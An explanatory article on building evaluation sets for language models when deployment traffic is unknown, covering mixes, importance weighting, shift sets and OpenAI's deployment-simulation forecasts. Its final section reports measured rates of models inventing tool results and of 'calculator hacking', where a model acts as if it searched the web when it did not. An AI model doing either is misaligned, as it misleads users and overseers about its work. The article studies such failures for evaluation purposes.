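# Choosing evaluation and audit sets for language models when the deployment distribution is unknown

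## What an evaluation set measures, and what is unknown about deployment

Developers, buyers and regulators judge a language model by running it on a collection of text inputs, called an evaluation set, and grading the text it produces. The collection is usually called an audit set when someone will have to answer for the judgement, as with a decision to release a model or to buy one for a hospital. In the simplest case, each output either passes or fails, and the failure rate is the share that fails.

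Once the model is in use, people will send it inputs that are not in the evaluation set. The deployment distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in use, and nobody can observe it before release. The evaluator usually has a reference distribution, which is the known distribution that the available test inputs came from, such as last quarter's traffic to an earlier model. Choosing an evaluation set is difficult because the two distributions may differ by an amount nobody can measure in advance.

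A test score can be interpreted in two ways, even without considering deployment. *New Report*, which the US standards institute NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the model's performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it has to account for which questions happened to be included in the set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Performance in deployment is a third quantity, because users may ask questions unlike those in the benchmark.

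For many benchmarks, it is hard to say what wider population the items represent. Of the benchmarks that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed, 27.0% used convenience sampling, meaning their makers took items that already existed, and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. For instance, a benchmark built from a mathematics competition that bans calculators contains numbers that the competition's writers picked to keep the arithmetic easy.

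### The mix alone can change the verdict

Evaluators make the problem manageable by dividing traffic into strata: kinds of input, such as languages or task types. The shares of the strata in a given distribution are its mix. If stratum $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of deployed traffic and the model fails on a fraction $f_k$ of it, the deployed failure rate is

$$F(q) = \sum_k q_k f_k .$$

An evaluator can measure each $f_k$ before release by grading enough prompts from that stratum, but grading can't determine the $q_k$, because they depend on future users.

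A model's expected accuracy in deployment can depend heavily on the mix of questions it receives. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two reading-comprehension sets. It answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ (yes/no questions about short passages) and 55.2% on RACE-H (multiple-choice questions at high-school level). If nine in ten deployed questions are like BoolQ and the rest are like RACE-H, its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 90.9 + 0.1 × 55.2, or 87.3%. With the shares swapped, it is 58.8%. A buyer who tolerates one failure in five would accept the model in the first case and reject it in the second.

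With two strata, a new mix changes the overall score by the change in one stratum's share multiplied by the gap between the two strata's scores. Here that is 0.8 × 35.7 points, or about 28.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same two sets, so the same change in mix would lower its overall score by 4.8 points. An evaluator can therefore tell how much the mix matters before knowing anything about the users, at least for the strata someone has thought to separate.

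GPT-4o's score of 55.2% on RACE-H is somewhat suspect. The other three models in the experiment, including the smaller GPT-4o-mini, scored between 82% and 86% on that set. The paper's description of its fitted curves also places GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini there, which contradicts its table of scores. An error in extracting the model's answers could produce such a low score. If the score is wrong, the arithmetic of mixes still holds, but a conclusion about GPT-4o based on that score would not.

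Changing the mix can also change how models rank. On these point estimates, GPT-4o is the worst of the four models at a 90/10 mix and the best once BoolQ-like questions exceed about 97% of traffic. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) reports the same effect among methods that retrieve packaged instructions, or "skills", for AI agents. Its 1,235 test queries fall into three types, and the largest has 774 queries, so it dominates the pooled score. Without any change in predictions, one method leads when that type gets no weight and another leads when it gets half the weight or more.

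A pooled average always implies some mix, even if nobody chose it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set their default weights in proportion to dataset size, 48.3% BoolQ and 51.7% RACE-H, and say that this stands in for usage data they did not have. Many researchers publish averages that rest on the same assumption without mentioning it. An evaluator who cannot settle on one mix can still list those that seem possible (a shift set) and compute $F(q)$ for each.

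### When the results change along with the inputs

The formula holds each $f_k$ fixed as the shares change. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the model's chance of failing on any given input does not. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) relies on this assumption for its deployment-weighted scores, as does nearly every method that reuses old grades for a new population.

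The assumption can break in several ways. A vendor may update the model, or a fact may change so that last year's right answer is now wrong. Prompts can also get harder inside a stratum without changing their label. In all these cases the failure rates themselves move, from $f_k$ to some new $g_k$. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) calls this an outcome shift and splits the total change in average performance into two parts. In the notation used here, with $p_k$ for the reference shares, the split is

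$$\sum_k q_k g_k - \sum_k p_k f_k = \underbrace{\sum_k (q_k - p_k) f_k}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_k q_k (g_k - f_k)}_{\text{outcome shift}} .$$

A hypothetical customer-support assistant fails on 5% of billing requests and 20% of technical requests. The reference traffic is 80% billing and 20% technical, so its overall failure rate is 8%. After launch the mix is 60/40, which by itself raises the rate to 11%. Then the company changes its product and the assistant starts to fail on 30% of technical requests, which raises the rate to 15%. Covariate shift accounts for three of the seven added points and outcome shift for the other four. The evaluator could have computed the first three from the old grades and the new mix, but would have had to grade new outputs to find the other four.

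How much of a change counts as covariate shift and how much as outcome shift depends on how finely the strata divide the traffic. Suppose users move from easy technical questions to hard ones. This looks like an outcome shift if all technical questions share one stratum, but it is a covariate shift if easy and hard questions have separate strata. Better strata therefore let evaluators compute more of a model's future performance from old grades.

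Comparing old and new failure rates also requires inputs that occur in both periods. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore defines a shared distribution, limited to inputs found in both populations, and compares the failure rates there. A kind of request that first appears after launch has no earlier failure rate, so the split does not cover it.

### Importance weights and overlap

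Under covariate shift, an evaluator can correct for a test sample whose mix of inputs differs from deployment by weighting the results. The importance weight of an input is its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the test sample, which for stratum $k$ is $w_k = q_k / p_k$. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) defines the weight of a single audio clip as the same ratio, with probability densities in place of frequencies, and adds that both densities are unknown in practice, so the evaluator has to estimate the weights from data.

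Suppose the support assistant is tested on 1,000 prompts in the reference mix, and it fails on 40 of the 800 billing prompts and 40 of the 200 technical prompts. If deployment is 60% billing and 40% technical, each billing prompt gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each technical prompt gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weighted count of failures is 0.75 × 40 + 2 × 40 = 110 in 1,000, which matches the 11%.

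Reweighting works only if every kind of input that occurs in deployment had some chance of entering the test sample, a requirement known as overlap. If a tenth of deployed requests are in Portuguese and the sample could never have contained a Portuguese prompt, reweighting can't correct the estimate, because there are no Portuguese results to weight. The evaluator can then give only a range for the overall failure rate. If the model fails on 11% of the other requests, that range runs from 9.9%, if it never fails in Portuguese, to 19.9%, if it always does.

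How much two samples of traffic overlap depends on how the evaluator describes the prompts as well as on the data. Long prompts rarely repeat word for word, so two samples barely overlap when compared by exact text. They overlap once the evaluator groups prompts into strata, but the evaluator must then assume that the test prompts in each stratum resemble the deployed ones.

### Effective sample size

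Weighting costs precision, since a few heavily weighted results come to dominate the average. The effective sample size puts a number on the cost: it is the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, tie it to the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, which for strata is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{q_k^2}{p_k} - 1, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + \chi^2} .$$

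The divergence equals the variance of the weights, and it is zero when the two mixes are the same. For the support assistant it is 0.36/0.8 + 0.16/0.2 − 1 = 0.25, so the 1,000 weighted prompts give about as precise an estimate as 1,000/1.25 = 800 prompts drawn from the deployment mix.

That loss is mild, but it compounds across attributes. If deployment differs from the reference by this much on each of ten independent attributes (language, length, topic and so on), the factor of 1.25 applies ten times and the same 1,000 prompts are worth about 107. Sanz-Alonso and Wang cite earlier work in which the sample had to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep a single observation from getting nearly all the weight. This is a good reason to weight only on a few strata that affect failure.

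The formula is a fairly rough rule of thumb. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces its derivation and objects that the result depends only on the weights and ignores the quantity being measured. For the support assistant, the formula gives an effective sample size of 800. But the assistant's failures are concentrated in the technical stratum, which has few prompts and a high weight, so the standard error of the 11% estimate is 1.22 percentage points. A plain random sample of about 655 deployed prompts would be as precise.

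Missing strata are a worse problem. If the sample contains no technical prompts, every prompt in it carries the same weight and the formula returns the full 1,000, even though the sample has no data on 40% of the traffic. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which concerns panels of simulated consumers, warns of this inflation and adds a second check, based on how easily a classifier can tell the sample from the target population. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, the evaluator should abandon reweighting, whatever the effective sample size. Where the two do overlap, the same paper treats an effective size above 10% of the sample as adequate and one below 1% as poor; at 1%, a panel of 10,000 has an effective size of 100. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports the effective size next to the share of total weight that falls on the single heaviest observation,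 which is trivial to compute and shows when an average depends on one prompt.

### Estimating failures and finding them

So far we have considered how often a model will fail. People also test to find and fix failures, which calls for different inputs. Software engineers argued over these two aims long before language models existed. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call them operational testing and debug testing. Operational testers draw inputs at the frequencies expected in use, while debug testers choose inputs that seem likely to break the program.

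They asked whether debug or operational testing leaves a program more reliable after the testers fix every failure they find. Suppose a program has one failure region, a group of inputs that a single fix would cure. Users hit it with probability $q$ per input, and a debug test hits it with probability $d$. After $T$ tests, the expected failure rate is $q(1-d)^T$ under debug testing and $q(1-q)^T$ under operational testing, so debug testing gives the lower rate whenever $d > q$. If debug tests cost more, and the budget covers either $T_D$ debug tests or $T_R$ operational ones, the condition for small probabilities becomes $dT_D > qT_R$.

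When a program has many failure regions, whether debug testing or operational testing leaves the lower failure rate depends on which regions the debug tester finds. In what Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", the tester keeps finding failures in regions that users almost never reach and misses the region that causes most real failures. The result also depends on the number of tests. In one of their examples, a program has 20 failure regions, one of which is ten times as common in use as each of the others. Debug tests are good at finding that region but very unlikely to find the other 19. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. By 10,000 tests, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.0007, while debug testing has reduced it only to 0.0019.

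When failures are already very rare in use, operational tests will hardly ever trigger one. Debug testing is then the only approach that might improve the program further, but it cannot show that the improvement was enough.

These results assume that each fix removes its whole failure region and breaks nothing else. That is optimistic for ordinary software and more so for a language model, which is usually fixed by further training, with side effects that are hard to predict. The case for debug testing is weaker to the extent that the assumption fails, but the difference between the two aims does not depend on it.

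Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the distinction to language models and compares it to the difference between driving practice and the driving test. An instructor has a learner repeat the manoeuvres they get wrong, so the error rate in those lessons is a poor forecast of accidents. Zhao also cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of failures found is therefore a poor guide to how often users will encounter one.

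OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of test for one model. On conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly, 82.2% of outputs in the harassment category were acceptable and 17.8% were not. On a sample resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be flagged as possible harassment. The ratio of the two rates means little, because the second counts turns of every kind and OpenAI warns that its traffic estimates can be significantly biased. Even so, the first rate would be a very inaccurate forecast of the rate in ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns against using it that way, and repeats the warning for the hard sets in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

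One set of prompts can serve both aims if the evaluator plans for it. The method Zhao describes is to test failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, then apply importance weights so that the estimate reflects deployment frequencies. This requires a known probability of selection for every prompt. Adversarially selected prompts, which someone picked because the model was likely to fail on them or already had, seldom have a known probability, so they usually can't be weighted.

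## Describing the deployments to prepare for

An evaluator who can't observe the deployment distribution usually knows something about it, such as what the product does, who used the last version and which customers have signed up. They can use this partial knowledge in calculations by expressing it as a shift set, the collection of mixes they treat as possible.

### Where the knowledge comes from

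Logs of an earlier version of the same product are the best source, because many of the same people will use the new one. A pilot is the next best, but its users are early adopters, who differ from later users. Anthropic (2026) found in the March edition of its Economic Index that people who had signed up for Claude a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users.

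A developer with no logs can use public chat datasets. WildChat contains a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, with timestamps and approximate locations. It over-represents people willing to share their data in exchange for free access, which is how the queries were collected. It also predates most current uses of chatbots.

Published usage studies cover far more people, and repeated editions show how quickly the mix of requests can change. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) describes data that OpenAI released in October 2026. To produce the data, a language model sorted a million consumer requests a month by topic. Anthropic publishes a similar kind of breakdown for Claude.

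| Product and category | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to September 2026 | | |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related requests, all topics | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Claude, November 2025 to February 2026 | | |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
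| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Ten most common tasks combined | 24% | 19% |

Some of this movement is seasonal. The February sample for Claude covered one week, when students in several countries were on holiday. According to PPC Land, coursework fell by 12 points in those countries and by 5 points where schools were in session. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which follows a panel of ChatGPT users in the United States, also shows schoolwork questions falling by half over the winter break. Anthropic (2026) sampled every day for its June edition. Personal use was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the audit should represent use in an average month or on the busiest day of the year.

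Users can also move to a product that the study leaves out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and notes that it probably under-represents technical use. Programming requests may have fallen partly because programmers switched to Codex. Anthropic saw a similar migration from its chat product to its developer interface.

The way usage is measured also changes between editions of a study, so a difference of a few points may not reflect a change in what users do. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises OpenAI's first study, in which the share of messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. In the 2026 data the share is about one in five, and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) notes that the rise is smaller than in the earlier figures.

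Usage data from another company's product is a poor guide to how people will use one's own. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026, compared with the 4.6% of ChatGPT requests in the table. The definitions differ, but such a large gap probably reflects differences in who uses each product. Published studies are more useful for estimating how quickly a task's share of usage changes than for estimating the share itself.

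### Forms of shift set

The simplest shift set is a short list of mixes and everything between them. If the listed mixes are $q^{(1)}, \dots, q^{(J)}$, the set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_j \lambda_j q^{(j)} : \lambda_j \ge 0, \ \sum_j \lambda_j = 1 \Big\}.$$

A list suits a product with a few recognisable kinds of customer or season. Claude's weekday and weekend mixes would make a list of two, and any blend of weekdays and weekends falls between them. If each stratum's failure rate is fixed, the overall rate is highest at one of the listed mixes, so the evaluator only has to compute the rate for those. The drawback is that the set, which consists of the listed mixes and their blends, leaves out any mix more extreme than those listed.

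When knowledge comes one stratum at a time, it is easier to put bounds on each share:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ q : l_k \le q_k \le u_k, \ \sum_k q_k = 1 \Big\}.$$

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) bounds the failure rate of a system in which three models read a chemical's regulatory page and vote on its hazard statements. The bounds are 2.6 percentage points apart if 20% of requests concern substances with a single hazard statement, and 3.8 points apart if that share can be anywhere between 5% and 35%. Most of the uncertainty comes from limited testing of the models, so further tests would narrow the range more than better usage data would.

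Bounds on different strata constrain one another. If billing questions make up at least 50% of traffic and account questions at least 20%, an upper bound of 45% on technical questions has no effect, because at most 30% is left.

A third form covers all subpopulations above a minimum size. Suppose a company sells an assistant to many clients and the next deployment could resemble any one of them. If each client accounts for at least a share $\alpha$ of the reference traffic, the reference mix is $p = \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$, where $q$ is the client's mix and $r$ is everyone else's. No share in $r$ can be negative, so $q_k \le p_k/\alpha$, and the set is

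$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \Big\{ q : 0 \le q_k \le p_k/\alpha, \ \sum_k q_k = 1 \Big\}.$$

In other words, no importance weight may exceed $1/\alpha$. For the support assistant, whose reference mix is 80% billing and 20% technical requests, technical requests can reach 40% of a deployment when $\alpha$ is one half and 100% when $\alpha$ is one fifth.

An evaluator may know how much mixes have moved overall without knowing which way the next one will go. The set can then contain every distribution within some divergence of the reference. With the chi-squared divergence, which also determines the effective sample size, that is

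$$\mathcal{Q}_\rho = \Big\{ q : \sum_k \frac{q_k^2}{p_k} - 1 \le \rho \Big\}.$$

Within radius $\rho$, any one share $p$ can rise or fall by at most $\sqrt{\rho\, p(1-p)}$. For the support assistant, a radius of 0.25 lets the technical share range from 0 to 40%. The radius also limits how much precision is lost by reweighting. By the usual approximation, the effective sample size is at least $n/(1+\rho)$ for every mix in the set.

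The last form is a named change, such as "twice as many non-English users". The evaluator multiplies the traffic in each stratum by a factor $c_k$ and rescales:

$$q_k = \frac{c_k p_k}{\sum_j c_j p_j}.$$

A scenario in which non-English use doubles has to specify whether the number of non-English requests doubles or their share does. If 20% of requests are not in English and their number doubles while the rest stay the same, their share rises to 0.4/1.2, or 33%, whereas doubling the share gives 40%. The scenario should also specify whether the new users ask for the same things as the old ones. It is realistic, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports growth across regions and languages.

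The ChatGPT data give some idea of how these forms compare. Suppose an evaluator had used the July 2024 mix as the reference, with five strata: writing, practical guidance, technical help, media, and everything else. To include the September 2026 mix, equal bounds would have had to let each share move 12.8 percentage points either way. A chi-squared set would have needed a radius of 0.41, and a subpopulation set a minimum size of 22.7% or less. The sets also include mixes that never occurred, and these differ greatly from set to set. Writing could have reached 47% of traffic under the equal bounds, 64% in the chi-squared set, and 100% in the subpopulation set.

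Media requests account for over half of the chi-squared divergence and by themselves determine the minimum size, because their share more than quadrupled, even though it rose by only 6.8 points. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the media share climbed to 7.8% after the company released a new image model in April 2026. Someone inside the company could have anticipated this growth. A set that allowed for growth in image requests, with tight bounds on everything else, would have been much smaller than one with a radius wide enough to cover the same growth in any direction.

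None of these forms covers requests that fall outside every stratum. Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so the omission may be small over a few months. The evaluator can still reserve a share of traffic for unknown requests and count them all as failures when computing the worst case.

### What a short log supports

A pilot may yield only a few dozen requests, and the evaluator then needs bounds that reflect how little data there is. Bayesian statisticians would normally start from a prior, a distribution expressing what they believe about the shares before seeing the log. With a short log the choice of prior affects the answer, and few people can defend one in particular. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids the choice by fixing only the prior's total weight $s$ and considering every way of dividing that weight among the strata.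 As Tunctürk and colleagues give it, if $m_k$ of $M$ logged requests fall in stratum $k$, the expected share lies between

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m_k + s}{M+s} .$$

In effect, the evaluator adds $s$ imaginary requests to the log without knowing which stratum they belong to. The evaluator gets the lower end by assigning them all to other strata and the upper end by assigning them all to this one.

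Suppose 5 of 50 pilot requests concern refunds and the prior weight is 2. The share of refund requests then lies between 5/52 and 7/52 (9.6% to 13.5%). A stratum that never appeared in the pilot gets a range of 0 to 3.8%, which is more sensible than assuming its share is zero. If the log instead has 50 refund requests out of 500, the range for refunds narrows to 10.0% to 10.4%.

The interval allows for the shortness of the log, but its ends are expected values, and the observed share can by chance be further from the true share than either end is. A standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) for 5 in 50 is wider, from 4.3% to 21.4%. An evaluator who wants to allow fully for sampling error should use the wider range, at least for strata where the model often fails.

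Neither interval accounts for future change. OpenAI's monthly sample of a million requests would give an imprecise Dirichlet interval about 0.0002 percentage points wide, yet the share of writing fell by 12.7 points in 26 months. Both calculations also assume that the logged requests are independent. If one tester sent 20 of the 50, the log contains less information than 50 independent requests would.

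### Sizing the set by rehearsal

Past data can show how wide a range of deployments to prepare for. The evaluator holds out a month, a user group or a category and measures how far it differs from the remaining data, in its mix of inputs and in the model's results. Repeating this for every month, group or category gives a list of changes that really happened.

Suppose the company behind the support assistant has eight quarters of logs and wants its audit to hold for two quarters. It compares each quarter with the one two quarters later, which gives six chi-squared divergences: 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.11. A radius of 0.11 covers all six and lets the technical share range from 7% to 33%. If the next change comes from the same distribution as these six, it has about a one in seven chance of being larger than any of them. A careful evaluator would add a margin, because that chance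 is fairly high and six values from overlapping periods give less information than six from separate periods.

How much a held-out test reveals depends on what the evaluator holds out. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose three tests of whether a ranking of AI agents will carry over to new conditions. The mildest holds out a random part of the benchmark, and they regard a pass on it as uninformative. A harder one holds out a whole subset, so that agents ranked on tasks about chillers are tested on tasks about hydraulic pumps. The hardest uses tasks rewritten with new wording, names and dates. They also cite a competition in which teams' public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 on planning tasks and −0.13 on execution tasks. The execution figure is based on 13 teams, too few to distinguish it from zero or from a moderate positive correlation.

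Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used a procedure they call LENS to study 192 shifts in English prompts from WildChat. There were 64 shifts over time, 56 between user groups (defined by when people first appeared and how often they wrote) and 72 between regions such as California and Tokyo. They fine-tuned three small open models on 27 training sets, making 81 models, and tested each on prompts from a later period, another group or another region. GPT-4o judged whether each model answered better or worse than the same base model fine-tuned on data from that period, group or region. They also scored how similar the two sets of prompts were, using a measure that gives random halves of WildChat 0.96.

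| What changed | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The models lost 73% of comparisons on average across all the splits. The design partly explains why a new population looks much more dangerous than the passage of time. In the time splits, the opponent's training data also included the earlier months, so the two models had learned from much the same prompts, whereas in the other splits their training data had no group or region in common. The opponent may also have benefited from training on near-copies of the test prompts, since heavy users repeatedly send the same template. The loss rate also doesn't measure how often a model fails, because a model can lose 88% of comparisons and still give acceptable answers.

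Two of the findings still help in sizing a shift set. In the time splits, both the change in prompts and the loss grew as the gap lengthened, so a rehearsal should leave as long a gap as the audit will have to cover. The similarity score was also a poor guide to harm. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the models lost twice as often across groups, so an evaluator should measure results as well as prompt similarity. For an existing model, this requires graded outputs from each month, group and region, but no training.

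Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared random splits with held-out categories for buyers who use past test results to pick the safest model from a pool. They measured how much more often the chosen model produces harmful output on new prompts than the model that turns out to be safest on those prompts. Their data from the HELM Safety benchmark covered 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. With random splits, the gap was 0.3 percentage points for pools of two models and 3.0 points for the full pool. When the new prompts came from categories that the buyer had not tested, it was 4.5 and 11.3 points. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data, holding out whole task suites increased the gap seven- to ninefold.

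The size of this effect varies a lot. Only three of the seven safety datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined met their preregistered statistical criterion, though in three of the others some models produced no harmful output, which left little room for an effect. On HELM Safety, much of the gap comes from copyright requests. Without them, the difference between held-out and random splits for pools of two falls from 4.1 points to 1.1. The full-pool figure also depends on the grader, dropping from 11.3 points to 1.2 when one of the two AI judges decides alone. An evaluator who runs this kind of rehearsal should report the result for each held-out category, because an average can hide that one category produced most of the effect.

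### Sets that are too small or too large

If the shift set is too small, the deployment can fall outside it, and results can then be worse than the worst case the evaluator computed. An evaluator in July 2024 who allowed each ChatGPT share to move by five points would have been wrong about four of the five strata by September 2026. Rehearsals on short, calm periods make this mistake more likely, as do random splits, which reproduce sampling error but not change over time.

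Making the set of deployments very large creates other problems. If the set includes every mix, it includes a deployment made up entirely of the model's worst stratum, so the worst-case failure rate is the highest rate in any stratum. Almost every model is bad at something, so with enough strata almost every model will fail the audit. Choosing by the worst case can also select the wrong model. Suppose the support assistant, which fails on 5% of billing requests and 20% of technical requests, has a rival that fails on 14% and 18%. The rival has the better worst case, 18% against 20%, but the first assistant fails less often in every deployment where technical requests are below about 82% of traffic. In the reference mix, the first assistant fails on 8% of requests and the rival on 14.8%.

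When people can't agree on a size, the evaluator can work backwards from the pass mark. If the buyer tolerates a failure rate of 15%, the first assistant passes unless technical requests exceed two thirds of traffic, which is twice the highest share within the radius from the rehearsal. The product's managers can probably say whether two thirds of their customers' questions could ever be technical, even if they have no opinion about a chi-squared radius of 0.11.

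## Sampling from an earlier deployment

A shift set describes mixes of inputs, but the evaluator still needs actual inputs to run. A developer replacing one model with another can take them from the old model's traffic. Developers often save the conversations that went badly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach at OpenAI, which they call deployment simulation. They drew conversations at random, had the new model continue them, and used the resulting failure rate to forecast the rate after release.

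### The procedure

The evaluator draws user messages uniformly at random from the old model's recent traffic and deletes everything that follows each one in its conversation. The new model then writes the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the one it will be deployed in.

A language model then audits the new replies, searching for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The evaluator adds any important ones to the list of failure categories, writes a grading prompt for each category, and freezes the prompts. The forecast for each category is the share of simulated replies that its grader flags. After release, the evaluator runs the same graders on real traffic and reports how far off the forecasts were.

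Freezing the graders makes the two rates comparable, but both can still be wrong. A grader that misses half of all failures will miss about half both before and after release, so the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are too low.

The method samples individual messages, so long conversations are more likely to be selected than short ones, and the results are rates per reply. It simulates only one reply, so everything earlier in the conversation comes from the old model and from users reacting to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

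### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of the reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new ones on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

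Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", the adversarially selected conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Across the nine categories that have such prompts, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). When the categories without challenging prompts were included, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

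Results for violent wrongdoing, meaning help with violent crime, show how a hard set can mislead. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to the challenging prompts, which were saved conversations, rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In real traffic, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

The gap between 92% and 54% narrows if one category, extremism, is excluded or if small changes are counted. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts are in extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to them, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts. If small changes count too, it is 20 out of 27 against 16.

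OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a failure rate was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and model, predicted and realised rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale. But some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

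The forecast that nothing will change is therefore the one to beat, and overall the simulation did not beat it. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
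| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team scored each forecast $p$ against the observed rate $\hat\theta$ with the log loss

$$-\big[\hat\theta \log p + (1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)\big],$$

which is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true rate. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be lower). Common failures dominate this average. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, and lost more than that on fabricated facts and calculator hacking together.

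The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories. This comparison favours the simulation somewhat, because a forecast of no change must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. Evaluators also can't know before release which categories will change that much. I'm inclined to trust the old rate for estimating how common a failure will be, and the simulation for warning of a large change.

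Williams and colleagues also estimated rates from the challenging prompts, using a line fitted for each category to convert the unsafe share on those prompts into a rate in real traffic. The simulation came closer to the real rate than these estimates did in 6 of the 9 categories (p = 0.047). Each line has two parameters and is fitted to only three earlier models, so the estimates can be far off. For non-violent wrongdoing, the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 11.4. The team does not treat the comparison as confirmatory because they corrected an error in these estimates after seeing the outcomes.

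### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the traffic changed or because the test environment was unlike the real one. Simulating the new model on its own traffic, once that exists, separates the two. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the failure rate when model $X$ continues conversations from model $Y$'s traffic, and $r(X)$ for the rate when $X$ is in use. With $X$ as the new model and $Y$ as the old one,

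$$\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X \to X)}}_{\text{changed traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X)}}_{\text{test environment}} .$$

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual error was a forecast 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. If changed traffic accounts for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8.

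Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used in production, a problem they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the environment was faithful.

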